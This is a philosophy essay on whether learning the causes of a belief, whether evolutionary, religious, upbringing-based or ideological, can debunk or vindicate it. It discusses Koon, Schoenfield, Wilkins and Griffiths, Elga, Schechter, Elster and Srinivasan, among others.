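Calibrationism generalizes the independence requirement into the rule that, roughly, people should be as confident in a judgment as its independently assessed reliability warrants. The figure of 0.61 in the priming experiment is an example. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, uses calibrationism to rebuild the evolutionary argument against moral realism because he thinks the principles Joyce and Street relied on are defective.

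Koon begins with a story set in the year 2988. Explorers from Earth meet the Transarcturians, aliens with universities, cars and philosophers much like ours, who never enter some large regions of their planet. When the explorers ask why, the aliens say that these zones are forbidden, and that this is obvious. They feel an obligation to stay out, though they don't think the zones are dangerous. Their philosophers argue over whether to minimize the total time anyone spends inside or to balance the duty against others. The explorers find huge deposits of lead under the zones and hypothesize that the lead was once radioactive thorium, which did the aliens' ancestors no harm but caused mutations in their eggs and sperm. On this hypothesis, genes that made their carriers avoid the zones were more likely to survive unaltered. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear the hypothesis and the evidence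 for it, they can't justifiably go on believing that the zones are forbidden.

His argument about human morality runs as follows:

1. We have good reason to think that natural selection favoured our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs, namely cooperation.
2. If moral realism is true, this means that the balance of independent evidence suggests our moral sense is unreliable, unless some less suspect faculty can confirm its reliability.
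3. No such faculty can.
4. If the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.
5. So if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Koon hopes that realists will give up realism rather than accept this conclusion. The word "independent" matters because someone could reply that survival is good, so evolution favoured true beliefs by favouring those that helped people survive. A Transarcturian could similarly say that staying out of the zones is a duty, so evolution led his people to the truth. Koon suspects that any evolutionary debunking argument will struggle with such replies unless it includes an independence requirement.

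The second step is the most doubtful. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, the fact that evolution selected for cooperation may leave us with no idea how reliable our moral sense is, but Vavova's principle requires evidence that it is unreliable. Koon's story makes the step look easier than it is, because most readers already doubt that forbidden zones in the aliens' sense exist, while they don't already doubt that cruelty is wrong.

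### The pilot and the fuel

Calibrationism also conflicts with the standard account of how to update beliefs. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield 2025) explains the conflict with the example of a pilot flying to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. At first she is 0.5 confident that she does. She knows that her dial readings will strongly support one answer or the other, and after working through them she becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has probably been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. People with hypoxia feel normal but judge such evidence no better than chance. In fact, she has not been hypoxic and has reasoned well. Most philosophers who take such warnings seriously think her confidence should return to about 0.5.

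On the standard Bayesian account, a pilot's confidence in a claim after learning something should equal her earlier confidence in the claim on the supposition that she would learn it. Suppose that before takeoff a perfectly rational pilot would be 0.95 confident that there is enough fuel, supposing the dials give these readings. Supposing also that she will be short of oxygen when she reads them makes no difference, because her brain has no effect on the tank. So on the standard account she should stay at 0.95 and ignore the warning. Before takeoff she would expect this policy to give her more accurate beliefs than going back to 0.5. From her earlier point of view, she will therefore do better by disregarding some of her evidence, and learning whether she has hypoxia can be expected to mislead her. A pilot who had hypoxia might fail to carry out the policy, since she might misjudge what the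 dials support.

Faulty eyesight doesn't cause this problem, because the standard account can treat how a wall looks as an instrument reading, like that of the driver's fuel gauge. The obvious solution is to treat the pilot's reasoning as an instrument too, whose reading is "these dials support the conclusion that there is enough fuel".

Schoenfield shows that this solution undermines itself. To end up at 0.5 after the warning, the pilot must have started out undecided about whether the dials support the claim that she has enough fuel. Someone rationally undecided about that should be only 0.5 confident of the claim given the dials alone, which means that the dials alone don't support it. A pilot who followed this argument would know that the dials support neither the claim nor its denial. She could no longer sincerely judge that they support one, so she would have no judgment to treat as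 an instrument reading.

Schoenfield offers a different account of the pilot's response, which distinguishes the opinions a person can give immediately from those she would reach after careful thought. Before the pilot works through the readings, her immediate opinion is undecided, and she is unsure what her considered opinion will be. She normally treats her considered opinion as an expert's and adopts it once she reaches it. When she is warned that this expert is unreliable today, she goes back to being undecided. She can do this without being uncertain about what is rational. But her considered opinion doesn't follow the standard rule, since before takeoff she would have said that the readings settled the matter, with or without hypoxia. Schoenfield accepts this because she is describing how ordinary people respond to such warnings, not how a perfectly rational thinker would.

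## Reliable processes and vindicating histories

Schechter notes that learning about a belief's origin can vindicate the belief as well as debunk it. The warning about hypoxia gave the pilot a reason to distrust her judgment, but other facts about her past could have given her a reason to trust it. For example, her airline might compare every pilot's fuel estimates with the fuel left after landing and find that hers have been right for ten years.

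Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, explains both effects in the same way. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes work. Thurow (2014), in *Some Reflections on Cognitive Science, Doubt, and Religious Belief*, imagines a community that believes in aliens because of stories in the *National Enquirer*, which is known for making stories up. Once these people learn how unreliable their source is, they should give up the belief. If they had learned instead that the stories came from a carefully checked astronomy journal, the discovery would have supported their belief.

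We can't learn from reliabilism itself which processes are reliable. A driver can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but nobody can check all of their senses without using some of them. Evolution seems to offer a partial answer, because animals that often misjudged where the cliffs and predators were would not have survived long.

### Costly errors

Even Richard Joyce, who thinks that evolution undermines moral beliefs, makes an exception for simple arithmetic. If three lions are chasing you and two give up, concluding that none is left would be dangerous. Justin Clarke-Doane objects that the danger comes from the remaining lion, not from any fact about numbers, so the example may show only that our ancestors were right about lions. This objection matters more to someone who thinks that numbers are abstract objects than to someone who just wants to know whether she can trust her counting.

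In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths defend everyday beliefs more systematically against sceptics who say that natural selection favours useful beliefs rather than true ones. Wilkins and Griffiths think this is a false contrast. Some frogs signal by waving a back foot. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured this signal because it is quiet or because other frogs can detect it beside a noisy stream. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it for working beside noisy streams or for increasing fitness, because it increased fitness by working there. Similarly, forming true beliefs is one way to survive and reproduce. A sceptic therefore has to name something else that cognition is for. It must do something valuable, because the human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen.

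Wilkins and Griffiths expect evolved minds to make many mistakes. Quick rules of thumb save an animal energy for other things. When the evidence is incomplete, an animal can't reduce its risk of missing a predator without raising its risk of a false alarm. Selection should therefore give animals as much relevant truth as their limited resources allow, with no more error than they need to get it.

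This is less reassuring where one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. In an invented example, an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it runs away and loses 200 if it fails to run from a predator. If 2% of rustles in the grass come from predators, the animal loses 4 units on average by ignoring a rustle, so it should run every time. If it runs because it believes that a predator is there, 98% of those beliefs are false, even though selection favours the mechanism that produces them. An animal could do just as well by running while thinking that a predator is unlikely. So the harm caused by errors is good evidence that behaviour suits the facts, but weaker evidence that any particular belief is true.

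Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument that links true belief to practical success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 AD that, according to tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true. Everyday beliefs have such a bridge. Beliefs about quantum particles lack a direct one, because our ancestors gained nothing from being right about them. But science has an indirect bridge, because scientists defend their methods and results with observations and arguments that people can examine with their ordinary abilities.

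It is harder to link evolutionary success to truth for moral beliefs. Darwin thought that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If so, evolution gives social animals whatever conscience suits their way of life. A moral realist might look for an indirect link through moral argument, but moral arguments usually need a moral premise, whereas a physicist can start from an observation, such as the position of a needle on a dial. Wilkins and Griffiths also consider the defence that moral beliefs can be true without matching anything outside us. They find this less plausible for religion, since most believers think that God exists whatever anyone believes. No leading theory of how religion evolved uses the truth of religious beliefs to explain their effects on survival, and no serious theologian compares religions by their followers'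 reproductive success.

### Agency detection

Cognitive scientists of religion have proposed several natural causes of belief in gods. Some think such belief is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and others that it spread because it helped people to cooperate. One well-known theory, developed largely by Justin Barrett, describes a "hypersensitive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that makes people quick to sense a person or animal behind a noise or movement. Like a smoke detector, it tends to give false alarms rather than miss real agents, so people hear footsteps in the attic and see faces in clouds. Barrett doubts that it often creates belief in a particular god, but he thinks it helps such beliefs to spread and persist, for example when a Christian takes some event to be the answer to a prayer. Other tendencies may also contribute, such as attributing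 thoughts and wishes to anything that seems to be an agent.

The philosopher Robert Nola argued in 2013 that this mechanism produces more false alarms than correct detections, so nobody should trust the beliefs about gods that it supports. But its accuracy depends on the circumstances. Michael Murray points out that it might be unreliable when he hears creaking in an abandoned house but quite reliable when he hears someone whistling in the hall. Nola can't simply count experiences of God as false alarms, because that assumes God was not there.

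The evidence that people are hypersensitive is also thin. In six experiments published in 2019, Maij, van Schie and van Elk gave participants ambiguous stimuli such as points of light, geometrical figures and white noise. They sometimes detected agents who weren't there, but when the stimuli did indicate a human being, they generally tended to assume that nobody was there. Their supernatural beliefs made no difference to how readily they detected agents. People may react differently in a dark forest than in a laboratory, but these results are not what the theory predicts.

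Thurow thinks that even a well-supported theory of this kind would not undermine many people's belief in God. These people believe partly because of religious experiences, the appearance of design or the fact that there is something rather than nothing. If these are good reasons, people recognize them as good with a general ability to weigh evidence, and belief in God has an indirect Milvian bridge just as science does. To the objection that a natural inclination to believe in God would also make people accept bad arguments for God, Thurow replies that an inclination doesn't always spoil someone's judgment. Suppose a loving father is sure that his son is innocent of rape, despite some evidence of guilt. He is unjustified if his certainty comes from love alone, but justified if there is substantial evidence of innocence and he believes because of it.

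That is true, but both fathers may feel that the evidence is on their side. It would help to know whether people who don't love the son find the same evidence convincing. Similarly, arguments for God should reassure a believer more if they also persuade people who were not inclined to accept them.

Matthew Braddock's 2016 argument depends less on how any particular mechanism works. Whatever mechanisms lead people to believe in gods have produced an enormous number of false beliefs, as religious people themselves accept. A Christian who thinks that Krishna and forest spirits are imaginary can see this without assuming anything about her own God. If she were to answer that the mechanisms are good at detecting that something divine exists but bad at the details, they would support a much vaguer belief than the one her church teaches.

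### If God is behind the natural cause

Believers can also reply to any natural explanation of their belief. Freud explained religious belief as wish-fulfilment, and Marx saw it as the product of a disordered society. Alvin Plantinga argues in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that such an explanation discredits the belief only if the process behind it is not aimed at the truth, and that whether it is depends on whether God exists. If God made human beings and wants them to know him, he may have given them the wish that leads them to believe. Roger White notes that a believer will think God is responsible for whatever natural cause is found. A believer can also reject the claim that people would have believed in God even if God did not exist, because she thinks that without God there would have been no people.

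This is a good answer to a critic who takes no position on whether God exists but says Freud showed that belief in God is irrational. Such a critic needs a reason to distrust the process without assuming atheism. Braddock offers one, but Freud's explanation alone does not.

However, the reply doesn't restore any support that the natural explanation took away. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ruth is undecided about God and treats the fact that most people believe in a god as evidence. She gives this fact a probability of 0.95 if God exists and 0.3 if not, because she can't see why else so many people would believe. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, which raises her confidence from 0.5 to 0.76. Then she reads a convincing natural explanation and decides that widespread belief would have a probability of 0.8 even without God. The ratio falls to about 1.2 and her confidence to 0.54.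 If she adds that God could have used the natural process, she has a reason to keep the 0.95, but no reason to lower the 0.8, so her confidence stays at 0.54.

Plantinga would say that believers don't need to infer God's existence from evidence like this, because a belief in God can be warranted without argument if God designed people to form it. But someone who is wondering whether God exists can't use this to find out, because she would first have to know whether God designed her that way. A devotee of Krishna can make the same reply on behalf of Krishna, and each of Cohen's twins can say that God arranged for them to grow up in the right church. The reply shows that a belief with a natural cause could still be true and could even be knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that the belief is either.

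### Third-factor explanations

Moral realists usually can't say that moral truths cause people to believe them. Some instead offer a third-factor explanation, in which one fact explains both why people hold a belief and why it is true. David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and Knut Skarsaune have defended explanations of this type. In the earlier example of the belief that it is good to feed one's children, the fact that feeding keeps them alive explains why evolution favoured the belief and, if survival is good, why the belief is true. The match between the belief and the truth is then no coincidence, although neither explains the other. Skarsaune's version relies on the goodness of pleasure, and Wielenberg applies the strategy to beliefs about rights.

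Critics often complain that such replies beg the question because they start from a moral claim. Korman and Locke think this is the wrong complaint, and consider three things it could mean. It might mean that the realist uses claims that her opponent disputes. But if that were forbidden, meeting one person who doubts everything would leave her unable to justify anything. It might mean that she relies on her moral sense without independent evidence that it is reliable. But people rely on memory and perception in the same way, and a demand for independent evidence about every source would never end. Or it might mean that she uses her beliefs to argue that those same beliefs are in good order. Korman and Locke say that a general ban on this would also lead to sweeping scepticism.

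Korman and Locke's own objection is that the third-factor theorist has already lost the right to use her moral beliefs. She concedes that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs, and they think this concession undermines those beliefs directly. In their example, Neora believes in an all-powerful deity because of clear intuitions, then learns that she lives in a computer simulation. The designers found that the simulation broke down unless they made its inhabitants strongly disposed to believe in such a deity, and Neora accepts that no deity influenced any of this. She could reason that the deity could not easily have failed to exist, and that she could not easily have existed without believing in it, so she could not easily have been wrong. This reasoning is unconvincing because she has conceded that her belief has no connection to any deity.

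A realist might claim to be in a better position than Neora, whose reasoning contains no third factor. But the realist's third factor, that feeding children keeps them alive, can explain the goodness of feeding them only if we assume that survival is good, and that assumption is another moral belief with the same kind of origin. Jack's belief about a streak had a similar weakness in Korman and Locke's earlier example. A proton explained both the streak and his belief, but his reasons for accepting that protons cause streaks had nothing to do with what protons do.

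On this account, a believer who thinks that God designed the natural causes of her belief is in a stronger position than the moral realist, because she says that God does explain her belief. This advantage is odd if she has no evidence of God's involvement apart from the belief itself. Those who accept the independence requirement would treat the two alike, since neither may use the disputed beliefs to defend herself.

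### The luck of a good upbringing

A person who cannot explain why her upbringing led her to the truth can still say, like Dworkin's taxpayer, that she was lucky. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues that this is sometimes reasonable. He describes a scholar like Cohen who chose between Harvard and Oxford by tossing a coin. In one version, both schools teach the same standards of reasoning, but students break those standards by trusting the local experts too much. A scholar who learns this should become less confident, as a pilot should if she learns that she may have hypoxia. In the other version, the schools teach different fundamental standards, and the students at each apply theirs perfectly. Elga thinks that learning this gives the scholar no special reason for doubt.

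Elga admits that it would still be unsettling, and he suggests why. The scholar may reason that at most one school's view of the analytic/synthetic distinction can be justified, so he had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified one. He has no independent reason to think that he got lucky, so he shouldn't be confident that he did. Elga replies that a general sceptic argues in the same way. Some coherent sets of beliefs are unjustified, and nobody has independent reason to think that her own isn't one of them, so nobody should be confident that it isn't. Both arguments move from a lack of independent reason to a lack of any good reason. Elga thinks that whatever blocks this step in the sceptic's argument will also block it in the scholar's.

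That doesn't follow if Vavova is right to distinguish possible error from probable error. The sceptic only points out that error is possible, while the scholar has evidence that about half the people in his position get it wrong. A rule that requires positive evidence of error would rule out the sceptic's argument but not the scholar's worry.

Elga considers a coin toss that decided whether someone's brain would go into a vat, and he agrees that "I got lucky" is a feeble response. He thinks this case differs from cases about considered judgments, because people can step back from how things look and correct for it, as drivers do with a wing mirror, but they can't always step back from their considered judgments. In his example, Jill believes in God and her twin brother Jack doesn't. Their parents confess to having tossed a coin when the twins were infants to decide which of them would get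 a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive, and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill sees a video and a newspaper report about this, so she should believe it happened. But the treatment also affects how she judges this news. Whatever opinion she ends up with, she should think that it depends partly on the coin. If that always made an opinion unreasonable, no reasonable person could learn such a thing about herself, which Elga thinks is absurd.

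This shows that people must sometimes stand by judgments that depended on chance, but not that Jill may stand by a confident belief in God, since she could become undecided instead. If Jack did the same, their opinions would no longer depend on the toss. Elga can rule that out only by stipulating that the treatments are strong enough to prevent it.

Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, objects that Elga overlooks a standard of reasoning that most people share. By this standard, a theory is worse if it treats as an accident something that calls for explanation, and people's reliability about a whole subject calls for explanation. Someone who learns that she could be reliable only by accident therefore has reason to give something up, possibly the claim that she is reliable. Even if she had followed her standards perfectly before, by those same standards she should now be less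 confident. Schechter adds that if Elga were right, a familiar argument against abstract mathematical objects would be worthless. According to that argument, if numbers exist outside space and time and cause nothing, nobody can explain why mathematicians are so often right.

Schechter compares two stories in which God implants standards of reasoning in him. In the first, God chooses the correct standards out of benevolence. In the second, God chooses among many coherent sets by tossing coins. Schechter finds the second story much more unsettling, although in neither does he have an independent reason to think that his standards are correct. Elga's diagnosis therefore doesn't explain the difference. Schechter attributes it to the fact that, in the second story, nothing would explain why his standards were correct. He makes a possible exception for the most fundamental rules of reasoning, because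 it may be impossible to follow rules that tell you not to trust them.

Schechter has the stronger argument here, but people may too easily find an explanation that satisfies them. Jill could say that God made the coin land in her favour. Jack can't give that kind of explanation for his atheism, even though he and Jill learned exactly the same thing about their beliefs. Jill's explanation shouldn't entitle her to be more confident than Jack is unless she has a reason to accept it that didn't come from the treatment.

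Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, criticizes those who use the origins of philosophical judgments to cast doubt on them. They often claim to argue from outside philosophy, using only science or common sense, which they take to be neutral. But if a psychologist shows that being at Oxford changed a student's mind, she still needs a principle about which influences matter to show that the student should change it back, and that principle is itself a philosophical judgment. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) calls the worry that contingent origins undermine our ideas "genealogical anxiety". She doubts that critical histories of ideas are best defended as attacks on justification. These arguments don't make a lucky upbringing a reason to be confident, but they do mean that a critic has to defend her assumption that luck of this kind is a defect.

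### What a concept is for

Some philosophers give vindicating histories of concepts rather than beliefs, and these histories can be partly imaginary. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks why people would have a concept of knowledge. He imagines a simple society whose members need true beliefs about their surroundings and must often get them from each other. Someone who wants to cross a river, for example, needs to pick out a person who is likely to be right about the current and willing to tell her. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge developed from this need to identify good informants.

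Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) extends the approach to two virtues, taking care to get things right and saying what one believes. People in different places see different things, so a group gains by pooling what its members know. But each member may gain more by listening to others and keeping quiet, or by lying. Williams argues that truthfulness can serve the group reliably only if people value it for its own sake. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Matthieu Queloz compares such histories to reverse engineering, because they start from a human need and show how a practice meets it. Like a model, a history can show this even if it is simplified or invented, whereas an ordinary debunking argument depends on what actually caused the belief.

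A history of this kind may show that a practice is worth keeping without showing that the beliefs involved are true. If belief in watchful gods helped early societies to cooperate, people had a practical reason to encourage it, but it could have helped just as much if no gods existed. The practice of identifying good informants, by contrast, would be no use to the woman at the river unless the people it picked out were usually right about the current. Even so, she can't learn from Craig's history whether the particular man she has asked knows how deep the water is today.

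## Ideology critique

Craig and Williams described practices that help a whole group. But some shared beliefs, such as the belief that a king rules by the will of God, seem to help a few people at the expense of the rest. Ideology critique tries to discredit such beliefs by showing which social interests they serve.

### Marx, Nietzsche and Freud

The philosopher Paul Ricoeur grouped Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as a "school of suspicion" because each explained widespread beliefs by causes the believers did not recognize.

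Marx's *Capital* (1867) describes the market in which employers hire workers. Both sides seem free and equal, since one owns money, the other owns an ability to work, and they agree to an exchange. Someone who looks only at the exchange will think wages are a fair bargain. Marx thought this appearance hid the fact that workers have nothing else to sell and must work for some employer, who profits from what they produce.

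In the *Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche suggested that people too weak to take revenge on their masters came to say they did not want it, renamed their timidity "humility", and called their masters evil. On this account, resentment explains why people now admire meekness.

In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Freud traces religious belief to childhood. A small child is helpless and longs for a father's protection. Adults are still helpless against illness and death, and Freud thought that belief in God satisfies the same longing.

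Leiter, in *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, reads Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as naturalists, who saw philosophy as continuous with the empirical study of the world. On his reading, identifying the real causes of people's conscious beliefs helps to criticize them. If resentment or a wish produced a belief, we have reason to suspect it, though it may still be true. According to a review in Reading Religion, Andrew Dole similarly thinks the three were explaining causes and not, as Ricoeur's label suggests, interpreting hidden meanings. If so, their criticisms depend on whether their explanations are correct, and Nietzsche supported his mostly with etymology and conjecture.

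### Falsity, function and origin

Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) distinguishes three ways of criticizing an ideology, which Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, call epistemic, functional and genetic. An epistemic critique is that a belief is false or that people form and spread it in a defective way. A functional critique is that the belief supports something bad, such as an unjust government. A genetic critique is that the belief comes from a discreditable motive its holders are unaware of.

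Freud called religious beliefs illusions, meaning that wishes produce them, but he noted that a belief with this origin can still be true. His example is a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

A belief's function doesn't show that it is false either. The belief that washing your hands prevents infection benefits soap manufacturers, and it is true. A critic who points to the benefit also has to argue that the manufacturers' influence explains why people hold the belief, and that this influence would have produced it whether or not it was true. Even then, she has only an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the belief's grounds rather than a reason to think it false.

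McBrayer argues that to show that the belief is probably false, the critic needs a reason to think that its source tends to produce falsehoods. One of his examples, a charlatan who has wrongly predicted the end of the world every year, comes close to being such a source. Powerful groups have less need to promote claims that people can easily confirm for themselves, but this is only a weak reason to think that what they promote tends to be false, because easily confirmed claims are promoted too, as in soap advertisements.

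### Are the poor lazy?

Suppose most of the better-off residents of a town believe that most poor people are poor because they are lazy. Many of the poorer residents believe it too, though they usually make an exception for themselves.

The belief benefits residents who would have to pay for more generous poor relief. It also benefits local employers, because people who are ashamed to claim relief will accept lower wages. And it flatters anyone who is doing well. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, mentions a Wall Street trader who thinks he deserves his wealth because he works so hard.

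None of this explains why people in the town hold the belief. Suppose the local newspaper belongs to a landlord who resents paying for relief. He prints every case he can find of someone who claims relief and refuses work, and he ignores people who look for work and find none. Better-off residents seldom meet poor people, and they rely on his paper for information about them.

Helen, one of these residents, has three grounds for her belief. The paper printed 40 stories about idle claimants last year, nearly everyone she knows agrees with her, and she once hired a man from a poor street who soon stopped turning up. Then she learns about the landlord's policy. In a town of this size, the landlord could have found 40 such stories whether a tenth of the poor were idle or most of them were, so the likelihood ratio of the stories is close to 1. Her friends read the same paper, so their agreement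 adds little. Her experience with the man she hired is still evidence, but it is a single case. Helen should become much less confident, although she has learned nothing that shows the poor work hard.

Suppose the council now surveys 1,000 poor households. In 450, someone has a badly paid job. In another 300, every adult is ill, disabled or caring for small children, and in 150, someone is looking for work. In the remaining 100, nobody works or looks for work, though some of those people may have given up after many rejections. Helen now has good reason to think her belief is false, and the survey would have been just as good a reason if the newspaper had been scrupulously fair. If the survey had instead found that people in 700 households had turned down suitable jobs out of idleness, it would have supported her belief, despite what she had learned about the landlord. From learning about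 him, she knew which of her old evidence to discount, but not what the survey would find.

The opposite belief, that poverty mostly comes from low wages and bad luck, also benefits some people, such as those who would receive more relief and the politicians who want their votes. If benefiting someone were enough to discredit a belief, Helen would have to reject this one too.

### Benefits and mechanisms

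Jon Elster's *Belief, Bias and Ideology* (1982) objects to critics who explain a belief merely by identifying a group that benefits from it. Rain benefits umbrella sellers, but that doesn't explain why it rains. The benefit comes after the belief, so a critic must show how the benefit, or someone's expectation of it, leads people to hold the belief. Elster adds that the beliefs people acquire from their social position need not serve their interests. A shopkeeper might assume that a national economy works like his shop and vote for cuts that ruin his trade.

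G. A. Cohen, a leading defender of functional explanation in Marxism, argued that people can have good evidence that a thing's effects explain why it exists before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did about the organs of animals before Darwin. Elster replied that a belief and a benefit might regularly occur together because something else causes both. Cohen may be right about explanation in general, but a debunker has a further reason to look for the mechanism, because she can't tell whether people were responding to evidence until she knows how they came to hold the belief.

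The landlord's policy is the simplest sort of mechanism, in which somebody spreads a belief on purpose. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, finds an early theory of this kind in an 1832 work by William Benbow. Benbow thought ordinary people had the power to free themselves but did not know it, and that the ruling classes encouraged this ignorance because they benefited from it.

A belief can also spread because of its effects without anyone intending this. Srinivasan compares the process to natural selection, though she says it is hard to identify what does the selecting in a society. Suppose the town once had two newspapers, whose owners did not care about poor relief. Local employers preferred to advertise in the one that blamed the poor, and the other went out of business. The surviving paper's view now dominates because it suits employers, but nobody set out to deceive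 anyone.

Wishful thinking could explain why the well-off think they deserve their money, but it is less able to explain why poor people agree. Some Marxists explain this by appealing to experiences that both groups share. Nancy Hartsock, whom Srinivasan quotes, points out that workers buy and sell things just as capitalists do, so they also tend to see society as a series of free exchanges. This is a plausible mechanism, but the benefit to capitalists plays no part in it, since workers would form the same belief in the same way even if it harmed capitalists.

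The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) describes a "dominant ideology thesis", based on a remark by Marx and Engels that the thoughts of the dominant class are the dominant thoughts in every age. The thesis is that a ruling class forms beliefs that serve its interests, the classes below it largely adopt them, and this explains why those classes remain subordinate. Each step needs its own mechanism. Marx provides little help, since *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three accounts of ideology in his work, none developed in detail, and doubts that they are all compatible.

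A claim about ideology should also be open to refutation. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss as saying that a critical theory can give us knowledge only if we know what would confirm or falsify it. Suppose a critic says that poor people who accept a newspaper's view have been duped, and that those who reject it have seen through the newspaper. She can then explain any result of a survey of their opinions, so no survey can support her theory.

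### The critic's own position

Marxists explained their opponents' ideas by the opponents' place in society. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that nobody can consistently explain only their opponents' ideas this way, because the critic has a place in society too. The problem is as old as the word "ideology", which Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined around the time of the French Revolution to name a science that would study how people's ideas arise and correct their errors. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, asks why Destutt de Tracy and his colleagues thought their own reason had escaped the social influences they found everywhere else.

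The critic may still be right, but she needs to explain why her position is better than her opponents', or why it needn't be. Mannheim suggested that intellectuals can combine the partial views of different classes because they come from many classes and have no firm attachment to any of them. But intellectuals also have interests of their own, including an interest in persuading people that society needs them.

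Eagleton thinks a critic can work from within her society, using what Marxists call immanent critique, which starts from the society's own tensions. If the people of Helen's town say that everyone should get what they have earned, a critic can ask them about the landlord's inheritance. Ng (2025), following Geuss, likewise holds that a critique of ideology belongs to the society it criticizes, just as a critique of reason has to use reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks criticism requires a view from nowhere. But the critic still has to judge which of her society's standards to keep, and her upbringing may have influenced that judgment too.

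Standpoint theorists argue that some social positions are better than others for learning certain truths. Georg Lukács said this about workers, who experience in the workplace what the labour market conceals. Hartsock extended the idea to women, because of their work raising children and caring for people. Both thought that people have to achieve the standpoint, usually through political activity with others, and do not get it automatically from their social position.

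The basic idea is plausible and can sometimes be checked. A poor woman in Helen's town knows how many jobs she has applied for, and Helen doesn't. But the woman may be no better placed than Helen to know what causes unemployment across the country. The theory becomes harder to test when only those who accept a certain political analysis count as having achieved the standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Lenin's followers came to use "class consciousness" for the correct party line and "false consciousness" for any departure from it. A worker's disagreement with the party then didn't count as evidence against the party line.

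### Radical externalism

*Radical Externalism* suggests another answer to Mannheim, one that depends on what justifies a belief. Internalists think that only the believer's mental states matter, and most of them mean states that she can discover by reflection. Externalists, such as reliabilists, think that the belief's connection to the world matters too. Srinivasan defends externalism with three imagined cases.

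Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's family. The friend's father is polite, but she leaves convinced that he is racist and can't say why. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle signs of it, as she reliably does.

Charles, who comes from a working-class family, joins an Oxford college as a fellow. His colleagues express surprise that he is well spoken and nickname him "Chavvy Charles". He reports this to the college's Master, whose judgment he trusts. The Master, who says he is working class too, replies that these are harmless jokes and that Charles's background has made him oversensitive. In fact Charles is good at recognizing class prejudice, and he is right about the college.

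Radha lives in rural India with a husband who beats her. She thinks she deserves it. Everyone she knows agrees, and she has thought carefully about the question.

Srinivasan thinks that Nour and Charles are justified and that Radha is not, although Radha is not to blame for her belief. If Srinivasan is right, social causes do not in themselves make a belief defective. They can help someone see the truth, as Charles's background did, or prevent it, as Radha's society did. A critic of ideology can therefore admit that her own views have social causes and still know that they are true.

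Charles has heard a debunking argument that he can't answer. Internalists usually say that such a person loses her justification, as when someone looks at a red sculpture and a gallery assistant falsely tells her that a hidden red light is shining on it. Srinivasan thinks the two cases are alike, so internalists can't rely on one and ignore the other. She uses the case of Thomas to answer the objection that political sympathies distort our judgment of her cases. Thomas grows up among people who all support abortion rights and who attribute his opposition to a hatred of women. In this hypothetical case, abortion really is wrong and Thomas is sensitive to this fact. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible, but she judges that Thomas too would be justified. Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, is unconvinced by her overall argument and says he isn't sure what notion of justification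 is in dispute.

Vavova's principle seems to require Charles to lose some confidence, since a man he trusts has given him a reason to suspect his own judgment. Suppose that Colin, at another college, hears the same speech from an honest Master. Colin really is oversensitive, and his colleagues tease every newcomer the same way. Srinivasan accepts that Charles's stubbornness would have kept him in error if he had been wrong. On her view Charles knows something and Colin does not, but this won't help either of them find out which position he is in. Either could look for evidence by asking how his colleagues had treated other new fellows. Likewise, externalism may allow that a critic of ideology has knowledge, but someone deciding whether to believe her needs other evidence.

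### What a way of thinking does

Critics can also set aside whether a belief is justified. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan argues that many critics ask what our beliefs, values and concepts do, for example whose power they strengthen. She reads Nietzsche this way. He seems to have cared less about whether moral beliefs are true than about their effect on the exceptional people he called "higher men", whom he thought morality held back.

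A more recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn's account of human rights, which he thinks became prominent in the 1970s. Moyn suggests that talk of human rights has helped legitimate Western intervention in other countries. He also thinks it has made room for growing inequality, because it focuses on whether people have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done more to improve the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is partly explaining why this way of talking succeeded, not blaming human rights, and that he wants people to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice. That is a fair reply, but Moyn's explanation still has to meet Elster's demand for a mechanism.

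Asking what a belief does is especially useful when the belief makes itself true. If men expect women to be submissive and treat them accordingly, some women may become submissive. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan is inclined to say that a man could then be justified in believing that his wife is submissive. Even though his belief is true, a critic can still object to how it became true.

Srinivasan uses "worldmaking" for attempts to change the world by changing how people represent it. For example, people who speak of "sex workers" instead of "prostitutes" are more likely to ask about labour rights. Feminists had to make "marital rape" an intelligible idea before the law could recognize it as a crime. She warns that new words are not enough, because other people have to take them up and systems of domination can adapt to them.

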